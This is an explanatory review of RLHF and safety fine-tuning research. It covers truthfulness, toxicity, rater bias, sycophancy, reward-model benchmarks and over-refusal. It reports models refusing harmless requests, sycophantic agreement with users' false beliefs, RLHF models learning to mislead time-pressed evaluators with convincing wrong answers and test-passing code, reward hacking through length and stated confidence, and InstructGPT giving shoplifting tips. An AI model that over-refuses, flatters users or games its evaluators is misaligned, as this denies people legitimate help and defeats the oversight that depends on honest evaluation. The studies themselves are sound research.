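| Score on TruthfulQA | 22% | 21% | 41% |
| Answers suitable for a customer assistant | 81% | 88% | 90% |

InstructGPT invented information less than half as often as GPT-3 but more than twice as often as the model trained with SFT alone. The paper gives InstructGPT's rate as 21% and the announcement gives it as 17%. Neither source explains the difference, but the SFT-only model's rate is lower than both. The full recipe's improvement over GPT-3 therefore appears to come from SFT.

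Some of the improvement over GPT-3 comes from doing the task that was asked. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt supplied a news passage about unemployment and asked for one positive and one negative trend. GPT-3 continued the article instead, adding new statistics and a quotation from an economist. A model that has learned to list the two trends and stop has far fewer chances to invent things.

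It is less certain that reinforcement learning made invention worse, because it did not start from the SFT model in the table. The researchers trained that model for 16 passes over the example answers and chose the final version by its reward-model score. They trained the starting model for reinforcement learning separately, for two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in. They give no invention rate for it, so we can't tell how much reinforcement learning changed the rate.

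Length could also explain part of the gap. Contractors gave each answer a single yes-or-no mark for invention, however long it was. If every sentence of a summary had a 4% chance of containing something invented, contractors would mark 8% of two-sentence summaries and 18% of five-sentence ones. That is close to the gap in the table, even though the two models would be equally reliable per sentence. Ouyang and colleagues do not report the lengths of the summaries, but in a different test, on toxic language, they suspected that the SFT model was writing very short or broken answers.

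Still, the result is unsurprising given the labels. A reward model trained on helpfulness-first rankings would tend to favour a fuller summary with one invented detail over a thin but accurate one. The SFT model learned from summaries people had written while looking at the source, so every fact it learned to state was in the prompt. In SFT on recall questions, the prompt doesn't supply the facts, so the 8% figure shouldn't be taken as evidence about that kind of training.

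The figures for invented information exclude questions the model had to answer from memory, without a source text, which the contractors did not check in the same way. These questions made up 12% of the customer prompts in the reward-model data, while summarization, extraction and question answering from a supplied text made up about 9%.

### Truthfulness without fact-checking

For questions without a source, both teams used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The models ranked differently on this test, with SFT alone doing no better than GPT-3 and InstructGPT scoring nearly twice as high.

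The size of this gain depends on the grader. Automatic graders gave the large RLHF models very big improvements, but Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these graders overstated the improvements, as two of the benchmark's creators pointed out. Human graders found "small but significant" gains, and the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

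The ranking can also depend on how one counts abstentions. In one version of the test, the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. Automatic graders then rated 85% of the largest SFT model's answers true, compared with 61% of InstructGPT's. But most of the SFT model's true answers were uninformative. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 32% of InstructGPT's.

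Bai and colleagues also found that RLHF improved TruthfulQA scores for large models, and that the improvement grew with size. They used a multiple-choice version, so their scores are not comparable with OpenAI's. They think the scores improved because they had told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful".

Bai and colleagues did not expect the crowdworkers to check many facts, and the workers often preferred replies containing broken web links, even though clicking a link is an easy check. In each of the reward model's three most confident errors on a separate test, it scored a polished but misleading reply above an admission of ignorance, a bias that later studies examined more closely. Bai and colleagues concluded that methods other than pure human feedback might be more efficient and effective for teaching honesty.

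That doubt seems justified despite the better scores. An educated rater may recognize a popular myth about heart attacks without looking it up, so comparisons can teach a model to avoid it. Gains on TruthfulQA are therefore weak evidence of a model's accuracy on rare facts, which a rater would have to look up.

Rewarding caution can also go wrong, because the model may not learn when caution is needed. OpenAI told its labellers to favour answers that admitted uncertainty, and the researchers suspect that this is why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. But when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and reported what "some experts believe" about the benefits.

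### Toxicity depended on the instruction

To test for toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues had the models complete sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, some of them already offensive. They ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be respectful, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. The table gives the 175-billion-parameter models' average scores from Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector, where lower is better.

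| | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| "Be respectful" | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| "Be biased and offensive" | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 by the paper's count, though its average toxicity score in the paper's table was only 16% lower. When asked to be offensive, its toxicity score was 40% higher than GPT-3's. Human raters found the same pattern in the first two conditions.

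InstructGPT had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones. An untuned model may fail to write polite text when asked, and may also fail to write abusive text. When a prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave practical tips. GPT-3's response was safer only because the model wasn't competent enough to answer, and instead produced more questions like the prompt, including one about getting away with murder.

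Ouyang and colleagues call this tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. It results directly from labels that put helpfulness first. The researchers considered training the models to refuse but left that for later, partly because they worried the models might also refuse innocuous requests.

The study reports no rate of harmful compliance or over-refusal. Early on, contractors marked whether answers were potentially harmful, but the team dropped this because it took too much guesswork about how someone would use the text. Contractors did mark sexual content, violent content and abuse of protected groups, but these appeared too rarely in answers to customers' prompts to reveal any difference between the models. Because harm is hard to find with ordinary requests, Anthropic's team had its workers deliberately look for it.

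### Separate data for helpfulness and harm

Bai and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons. In both, crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two possible replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any task they liked and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming), for example by asking for help planning a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* reply. The reward model later learned to score the less harmful reply higher.

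The team did not use SFT on human-written answers. Its starting model imitated the behaviour of a pretrained model whose prompt contains examples of good conversations. As training progressed, better models supplied the replies:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several answers, chosen by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
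| RLHF models, updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

The researchers then trained reward models on one kind of data and tested them on the other. The models picked the right reply much less often than chance, so what they had learned led them to favor the wrong one. A more detailed answer to a request for a robbery plan is more helpful to the person asking but also more harmful, and a reward model trained only on helpfulness will pick it. In red-teaming data, evasive replies mostly win, so a reward model trained only on that data will probably favor an evasive reply to a request for a recipe.

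The conflict looks so stark partly because the team collected data by red-teaming, which gathers requests where helping and avoiding harm diverge. Such requests, like asking for help robbing a bank, are rare in ordinary use. Reward models trained on both the helpfulness and red-teaming data learned to favour helping with ordinary requests and politely refusing harmful ones. Larger reward models did better on both sets at once and were much less sensitive to the exact proportions of the two. Some of the apparent conflict therefore came from smaller models' limited ability to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones.

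The policies showed the same pattern. Crowdworkers found it far easier to get harmful replies from models trained only for helpfulness. Models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness were much less harmful and still very helpful. To measure this, Bai and colleagues had people choose between two models' replies in live conversation. These choices rank the models but don't measure how often each one refuses acceptable requests.

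### Why early models recommended therapy

Some early policies trained on both goals advised users to seek therapy or other professional help at any sign of displeasure. A complaint about a slow train might get the same reply as real distress.

Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected the harmlessness data. Workers chose the more harmful reply at each turn, and that reply became part of the conversation, so the conversation grew more harmful as it went on. This was a good way to discover how badly a model could behave, but it left few examples of good behaviour. Although the comparisons could show that a refusal was better than a robbery plan, they never included an excellent answer to a harmful or sensitive request, such as one that explains the refusal and offers help with something safe.

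During reinforcement learning, a stock reply that avoids all harm gets a high reward, and a thoughtful reply need not score higher. The stock reply is also much easier to learn, because the policy only has to detect that a topic is sensitive, while a helpful answer has to be different each time. As a result, the policy over-optimized for harmlessness while its helpfulness lagged.

Later data collection made the imbalance worse. As the table shows, nearly all the comparisons between replies from improved models concerned helpfulness. The reward model kept learning what made an answer more helpful, but what it learned about responding well to harmful requests still came almost entirely from the starting model's replies.

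The team partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, which works much like giving helpfulness more weight in a sum of two rewards. Stock replies then earn less reward overall, but this can't teach the model what a good answer to a harmful request would be, because the comparisons still lack that information. Bai and colleagues advised other developers to have workers choose the better reply instead, and later reward designs score the quality of refusals directly.

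The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness here came from the training, not from the goals themselves. A sympathetic reply about the slow train would have been more helpful than a referral to a therapist and just as harmless.

### Repairing lost abilities

Both teams also checked whether RLHF had damaged other abilities, and in OpenAI's case it had. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and the translation test is from French to English. These three tests use different scales, and their prompts contained worked examples. The last row gives the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that automatic graders judged both true and informative.

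| | GPT-3 | SFT only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 25 | 27 | 75 | 69 |

RLHF alone lowered the translation score by a third. To limit this alignment tax, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the objective:

objective = average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT) + γ · average of log π(pretraining text)

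The last term rewards the policy for predicting the kind of ordinary text GPT-3 first learned from. The researchers used eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy wrote, with γ = 27.8 and β = 0.02. They call this version InstructGPT. It recovered all of the performance lost on SQuADv2 and most of that lost on the other two tests, and contractors liked its answers about as much as before.

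The researchers had less success with a stronger KL penalty, which they tried on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Even at 100 times the usual β, the lost scores did not fully return, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty compares the policy with its starting model only on the training prompts. A policy can stay close to that model on customers' requests for stories while its French gets worse. Pretraining text covers a much wider range, so it protects abilities that customers' prompts rarely require.

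The last row of the table suggests that this repair made the models less truthful. Mixing in pretraining text lowered the TruthfulQA score by six points for the full-size model, and from 52% to 29% for the smallest. These figures come from automatic graders, so the exact sizes of the drops are doubtful, but a drop makes sense because ordinary web text repeats the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests. Ouyang and colleagues warn that the method may bring back unwanted behaviour found in the pretraining data.

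Anthropic's larger models did not need pretraining text mixed into reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues left it out, and the models still improved on every standard language test they were given except TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts.

### How far a small group of raters can be trusted

OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so this is a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with the company's own researchers only about 63% of the time. Averaging enough of these noisy judgements can still give a reliable result, and a preference of 85% is much too large to be due to chance.

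More ratings do not remove errors that the raters share, such as overlooking false dates. Ouyang and colleagues collected only one label for most comparisons to save money, which also hides cases where raters would have disagreed.

New contractors confirmed InstructGPT's lead, which shows that the model had not simply learned the tastes of the 40 original ones. But the new contractors came from the same two companies, so their ratings can't show that the model suits the public. Of the 19 original contractors who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from Southeast Asia or the United States. The contractors were also judging responses to requests that other people had written, so they had to guess what those people wanted.

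The same limit applies to a test that Bai and colleagues ran for over-optimization. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one while scoring it with the other. The two reward models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the one used for training gave increasingly inflated scores. This gap is a useful warning sign that requires no extra human labels. But both halves came from the same crowdworkers. If those workers liked replies with impressive but broken links, both reward models would have learned to reward such replies, and their scores would have risen together.

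## Tests of what raters and reward models prefer

Researchers have looked for blind spots that raters share by showing people and reward models answers with known faults and recording which ones they prefer. The first of these studies, from 2023 and 2024, used models that developers have since replaced. In 2025 and 2026, other teams studied the same questions with newer data and looked more closely at reward models trained on raters' choices.

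### Confident errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers rate 900 texts, most of them written by language models, on a scale of 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request was associated with the largest drop in the overall score, much larger than the drops for factual errors and unfaithfulness to the source. A reward model trained on such scores would penalize a refusal more than a false statement, which would encourage guessing. The ratings provide little evidence about harm, because fewer than 1% of the texts were harmful.

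The error marks were unreliable too. As a check, the researchers sometimes showed workers a text that a model had written for a different request. The mismatch doesn't make the text's facts any less true, but the workers marked more factual errors in it. Apparently, their low opinion of the whole answer affected every other judgement.

In a second experiment, with 1,500 texts, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to tell the models to write either cautiously or assertively. The researchers checked 300 texts themselves for each kind of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary answers, while the researchers found fewer, probably because cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers concede that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

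### Agreement with the user

Raters may also favor an answer because it agrees with the user. Training on such choices can make a model sycophantic, meaning that its answers win approval at the expense of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 15,000 comparisons from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

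They then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic model of 2023, scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had used a reward model to pick each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts, so these answers were unusually persuasive, and the percentages don't measure how often ordinary sycophantic answers would beat corrections.

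Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, but the regression did not separate users who were right from those who were wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for 41,783 interactions from three datasets: Anthropic's; Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models; and Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

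| | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims by users | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore justified, and the claim that raters simply like flattery is too strong. But Chatbot Arena's users heavily favored agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims. The datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the contrast can't be attributed to the raters alone. Even a justified preference for agreement could mislead a reward model, which may learn that agreement is good in general if most users in the data are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this by training models on these data.

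### Wrong answers that convince

In theory, reinforcement learning makes the errors that raters overlook more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with people. One 7-billion-parameter model answered two-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. Another model of the same size wrote programs. The researchers trained the first model with a reward model learned from ratings of similar arguments and, separately, with one learned from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the second model for programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check code with a few simple tests.

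They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers to 250 questions per task. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgements. The table compares answers before and after reinforcement learning.

| | Reading, task ratings | Reading, Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
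| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first column, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two options, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The trained reading model invented more convincing statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that failed the full set of tests but passed the few that evaluators wrote.

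When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, which doesn't require any intention to deceive. The models were small, and three minutes is very little time for a passage of that length, so the size of the effect may not carry over to experts with time to check. The finding does apply to the hurried conditions in which people often produce preference data.

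### Length and stated confidence

Reward models also have a cruder bias toward longer answers. Singhal (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found in three settings that most of the gain in reward during RLHF came from longer answers. A reward for length alone reproduced most of RLHF's measured improvement over SFT. The bias came mainly from the reward models, which had learned it from preference data. One possible reason, according to *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), is that raters unconsciously take length as a sign of thoroughness, although a longer answer also has more room for errors.

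Developers can try to subtract the effect of length from a reward model's score. Earlier corrections often assumed that each extra word inflated the score by the same amount. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trained a small model to learn how the score varies with length, and improved results with both best-of-n sampling and DPO. But correcting one bias can leave others. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that several rewards designed for factual accuracy actually favored length, format or brevity. One rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography.

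*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models on two copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence score attached and the other with a low score. The reward models consistently favored the high-confidence copy, whether raters had chosen or rejected the answer. A policy trained against such a reward model gets a higher reward by claiming certainty about everything.

### One error from rater to policy

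Suppose a user says that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. The starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Raters who half-believe the claim choose the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model learns a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favor of agreement. The formula for the best policy then gives

new odds of agreeing = old odds · (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

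At β = 0.5, agreement rises from 20% to 36%. At β = 0.1, it rises to 94%, far above the share of raters who preferred it. If 60% of raters had instead chosen the correction, the same training at β = 0.1 would have cut agreement to 0.4%. A narrow majority among raters can therefore produce a policy that agrees almost always or almost never.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that, in general, RLHF increases agreement on a given prompt exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher among the starting model's agreeing answers than among its correcting ones. A few very high-scoring answers can therefore outweigh many good corrections when the KL penalty is weak, as in the museum-catalogue example.

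To measure how often this happens, they took questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own, produced 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As predicted, best-of-n sampling made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. The experiments start from reward models that were already trained, so the link to raters depends on the proof and on studies like Sharma's.

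Results from real training are more mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but they were already present when it began, so pretraining and SFT probably contributed. Best-of-n sampling with the same reward model reduced two of the three kinds they measured. Sycophancy has also occurred in deployed models, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

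### Benchmarks for reward models

A benchmark can expose such preferences before anyone trains a policy. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses 3,197 prompts from real users, covering 37 situations that test helpfulness and 12 that test harmlessness. Fourteen language models answered the prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 first listed what a good answer should contain and then scored the answers on a five-point scale. The researchers paired answers with different scores but left out pairs whose scores were far apart, which would be too easy. The benchmark treats GPT-4's choice as correct, though human annotators agreed with it on 75% of a sample of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs.

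A second test gives the reward model one good answer and several worse ones, and counts a success only if the model scores the good one highest. This is much harder than ranking a single pair. If the comparisons were independent, a reward model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly would score the good answer above three worse ones only 51% of the time.

Among the ten best reward models, rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge, came first on helpfulness but picked the best answer on harmlessness only 52% of the time. Starling-RM-34B, a specialized reward model with middling helpfulness scores, did so 67% of the time. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence of a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

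That reading needs some caution because ten models are few, and choosing models for a high combined score tends to create a negative correlation between the two scores. A model weak on one goal gets in only if it is strong on the other. Across all 19 models in the published results, the correlation is about +0.67, so better judges of helpfulness were generally better judges of harmlessness too. Some language models also gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their own safety training, which lowers their scores for a reason unrelated to judgement. The benchmark does show that the best judge for one goal may not be the best for the other.

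Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, report separate scores for factuality and safety. The reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. For the 475 factuality prompts, the researchers told some models to insert subtle errors, and kept an answer only when two language models agreed on whether it was accurate. Here are some of the leading scores:

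| | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6% | 96.7% |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 87.2% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 90.9% |

The top 21 models all scored higher on safety than on factuality. The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, but the result fits the evidence that false statements are hard to spot. Each safety item combines one refusal with three answers that comply, so a reward model could score well on safety just by rating refusals higher.

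When the researchers trained their own reward models, one public dataset of comparisons helped more with the safety score and another with the factuality score. Combining the two datasets gave the best average for every starting model they tried.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still uses the benchmark, testing new reward models on both RewardBench 2 and RMB. A newer benchmark, *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), inserts a single factual or safety error at different points in long answers and tests for each type separately. GPT-4o wrote the false statements to fit the surrounding text, while the safety errors came from a list of harmful phrases. The listed phrases may be easier to spot than plausible false statements, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

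### When a good score fails to predict good training

Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers per prompt. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers, averaged over seven tasks. But none of those tasks tested safety, and the correlation was weaker on PopQA, a test of factual recall.

The results of training with PPO were much less predictable. In 17 runs, very poor reward models gave poor policies, but those scoring between about 50% and 69% all gave similarly good ones. Some of the highest scorers barely helped because they were built from a different model than the policy. Results also suffered when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts than those used in PPO. The researchers advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model. An earlier study, *How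 to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF.

A judge can also choose the right answer for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two language-model judges that explain their verdicts before giving them. RRM-32B scored 88.5% on RewardBench 2 and Qwen3-14B scored 87.9%, and their scores were similarly close on two other benchmarks. Yet a policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward rose.

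The models' explanations differed far more than their verdicts. On RewardBench 2, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 37% of its correct verdicts, such as preferring a sympathetic reply for its bullet points, compared with 20% for Qwen3-14B. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to add bullet points without being sympathetic. But Qwen3-14B also comes from the same model family as the policy, Qwen3-8B, which could explain part of its success.

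### Improving the judge

Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters and giving them precise instructions and several worked examples, but they did not test these remedies. Instructions probably help most with errors that raters can see but have been ignoring. Wen's evaluators still failed even though they knew that only correctness mattered and were paid accordingly, so raters also need time and the means to check.

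Model-written critiques could supply some of that help, provided someone checks them too. Lai and colleagues rewarded a judge only when its verdict was right and its explanation matched a reference written by Gemini 3 Pro. On one benchmark, this cut the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons from 40% to 29% for a 14-billion-parameter judge. Training on verdicts alone raised that share to 47%, even though accuracy rose slightly. Policies trained with the new judges also improved. Gemini 3 Pro also decided whether explanations matched, so the method passes on any blind spots that model has.

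Replacing raters with a model does not by itself remove the preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values they thought likely to encourage sycophancy, such as empathy and supportiveness, and asked Claude Opus to write scoring guides for them. The guide for social harmony favored avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained with these guides wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the guides favored the opposite values. The effect is modest, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, but developers can find instructions like the one about corrections by reading the guides.

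Another option is to judge each quality separately. When Sharma's team put a request for truthful answers before the conversations that Claude 2's reward model scored, it selected less sycophantic answers. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. In the knuckle example, that penalty is 0.41, the same amount that the raters' bias added. Applying it requires reliably detecting both agreement and a false belief, and they did not test it in training. For stated confidence, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that small models trained only to be correct became overconfident. Adding a score that penalizes confident errors more heavily left one of them well calibrated.

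*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trained a reward model to rank answers by how seriously they broke a safety policy. The model beat the alternatives by a wide margin, partly because it was the only one trained for ranking and because some of the test pairs came from the same procedure as its training data.

Newer training runs also support Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models are harder to exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a policy trained against a reward model with 7 billion parameters raised its score mainly by writing more, while one trained against a 72-billion-parameter model kept its answer lengths much steadier and performed better. Size is not decisive, though, since the reward model with the highest average on RewardBench 2 had 8 billion parameters and beat several with 70 billion or more.

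## Experiments on fine-tuning data and refusal

A developer can also teach a model to refuse by adding refusals to the SFT examples, which doesn't require a reward model. This allows simple experiments in which researchers change only the examples and measure both harmful compliance and over-refusal.

### A few hundred refusals

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public dataset. Each safety example pairs a harmful request with a safe answer, usually a refusal. The requests came from Anthropic's red-teaming data, and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. They fine-tuned three pretrained models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on these mixtures and got similar results with each.

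With no refusals in the fine-tuning data, 44 of the first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding only 100 examples began to lower harm scores from two automatic graders, and adding 500 to 1,000 lowered them substantially. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed, consistent with what Meta had reported for Llama 2.

Bianchi and colleagues mostly report average harm scores, which don't show how often a model complies with harmful requests. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, repeated the method with 1,000 refusals on newer models and did measure this. The share of unsafe answers to harmful prompts fell to 5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 7% for Llama 3 8B, but only to 28% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B.

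As Bianchi and colleagues added refusals to the fine-tuning data, the model gave more over-cautious replies to 50 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as where to shoot a photo. With 2,000 refusals, it replied this way to more than half of the questions. With so few questions, the true rate could be about 14 points higher or lower. Still, the amount of safety data that caused serious over-refusal was only two to four times the amount that made the model much safer.

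Training models to refuse harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", gave less protection against harmful instructions, such as a demand for a step-by-step guide to breaking in. The models had apparently learned something about how harmful requests are phrased as well as what makes them harmful.

### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

The 50 questions came from an early version of *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). The full test has 250 harmless questions, written by hand, in ten groups. Some use a word with a second, dangerous meaning. Others use a figure of speech, ask about a historical atrocity, or set the violence in a video game. The researchers made harmful counterparts to most of them by changing as little as possible, so "kill a Python process" (close a running program) becomes "kill a person". The 200 harmful questions help identify models that comply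 with everything.

Llama 2's largest chat model, running with Meta's system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 22%. A typical partial refusal declined to help with "killing time" at an airport and then suggested ways to pass the time. Röttger and colleagues attribute such behaviour to lexical overfitting, meaning that the model is too sensitive to particular words. That can't be the whole explanation, because when asked how to kill someone in the game *Call of Duty*, Llama 2 replied that it could not give such advice "whether in a video game or in real life", so it had detected the context and still refused.

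Writing questions by hand is slow, and newer models answer nearly all of the harmless questions in XSTest. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful prompts in ten categories, then rewrote each one as five prompts that should be harmless but still sound suspicious. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. The resulting 80,000 prompts include a hard set of roughly 1,000 that several leading models refused. One prompt is a question about legitimate ways to protect assets from being discovered.

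In a check against expert labels, the voting models let through 16% of harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues estimate that this leaves under 2% of the collection harmful, but 2% of 80,000 is 1,600 prompts, which is more than the whole hard set. Leading models are more likely to refuse a harmful prompt than a harmless one, so the hard set probably contains a higher proportion of harmful prompts than the full collection. The ideal refusal rate on the hard set is therefore low but above zero.

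Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The models differ in size, training data and many other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that teaching a model to refuse one kind of prompt makes it refuse the other. Training experiments can test that directly.

### How harmless wording becomes a trigger

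Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, explain over-refusal as follows.

1. A training example pairs a refusal with a harmful request, such as one for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors endorse a product as genuine users.
2. Much of that request is harmless. People ask for help, create videos and endorse products for ordinary reasons.
3. The SFT loss falls as refusal becomes more likely after the whole request, and nothing in the loss identifies the part that justified refusing. The harmless parts become associated with refusal too.
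4. Someone later asks for help with an honest product video, and the model refuses.

To test this, they had GPT-4o remove only the harm from each training request. A request for help stealing documents from a locked filing cabinet became one about retrieving documents from a filing cabinet "legally and securely". GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless version to be less and less like the original. The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 8B refused them. That version's publisher had already removed most of its refusals, so nearly all refusals after training came from the new data.

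| | Before safety tuning | Trained on refusals alone | Trained on refusals and general examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless version | 4% | 100% | 71% |
| Paraphrase with the same details | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| One detail dropped | 3% | 100% | 64% |
| Several details dropped | 2% | 96% | 45% |

The middle column is weak evidence because a model fine-tuned only on refusals may refuse almost anything. The last column supports the explanation better, since refusals became less common as requests differed more from the training data. But paraphrasing a request made almost no difference, which suggests that refusals depended more on the subject and the actions described than on the exact wording.

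### Matched harmless examples

If harmless details trigger refusals, then training the model to answer harmless requests with the same details should help. Xue and colleagues took 248 harmless requests made this way, paired them with helpful answers, and used them in place of about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca. These are the results for the same version of Llama 3:

| | Before safety tuning | General examples | Matched examples |
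|---|---|---|---|
| Refused ordinary requests (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Refused school maths problems (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Refused OR-Bench's hard prompts | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Complied with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The model trained on general examples refused 96% of school maths problems, which is suspiciously high, since Bianchi's models learned from the same kind of data and kept answering everyday instructions. A model that refuses this often is a poor baseline, and the matched examples might look less effective against a well-tuned mixture.

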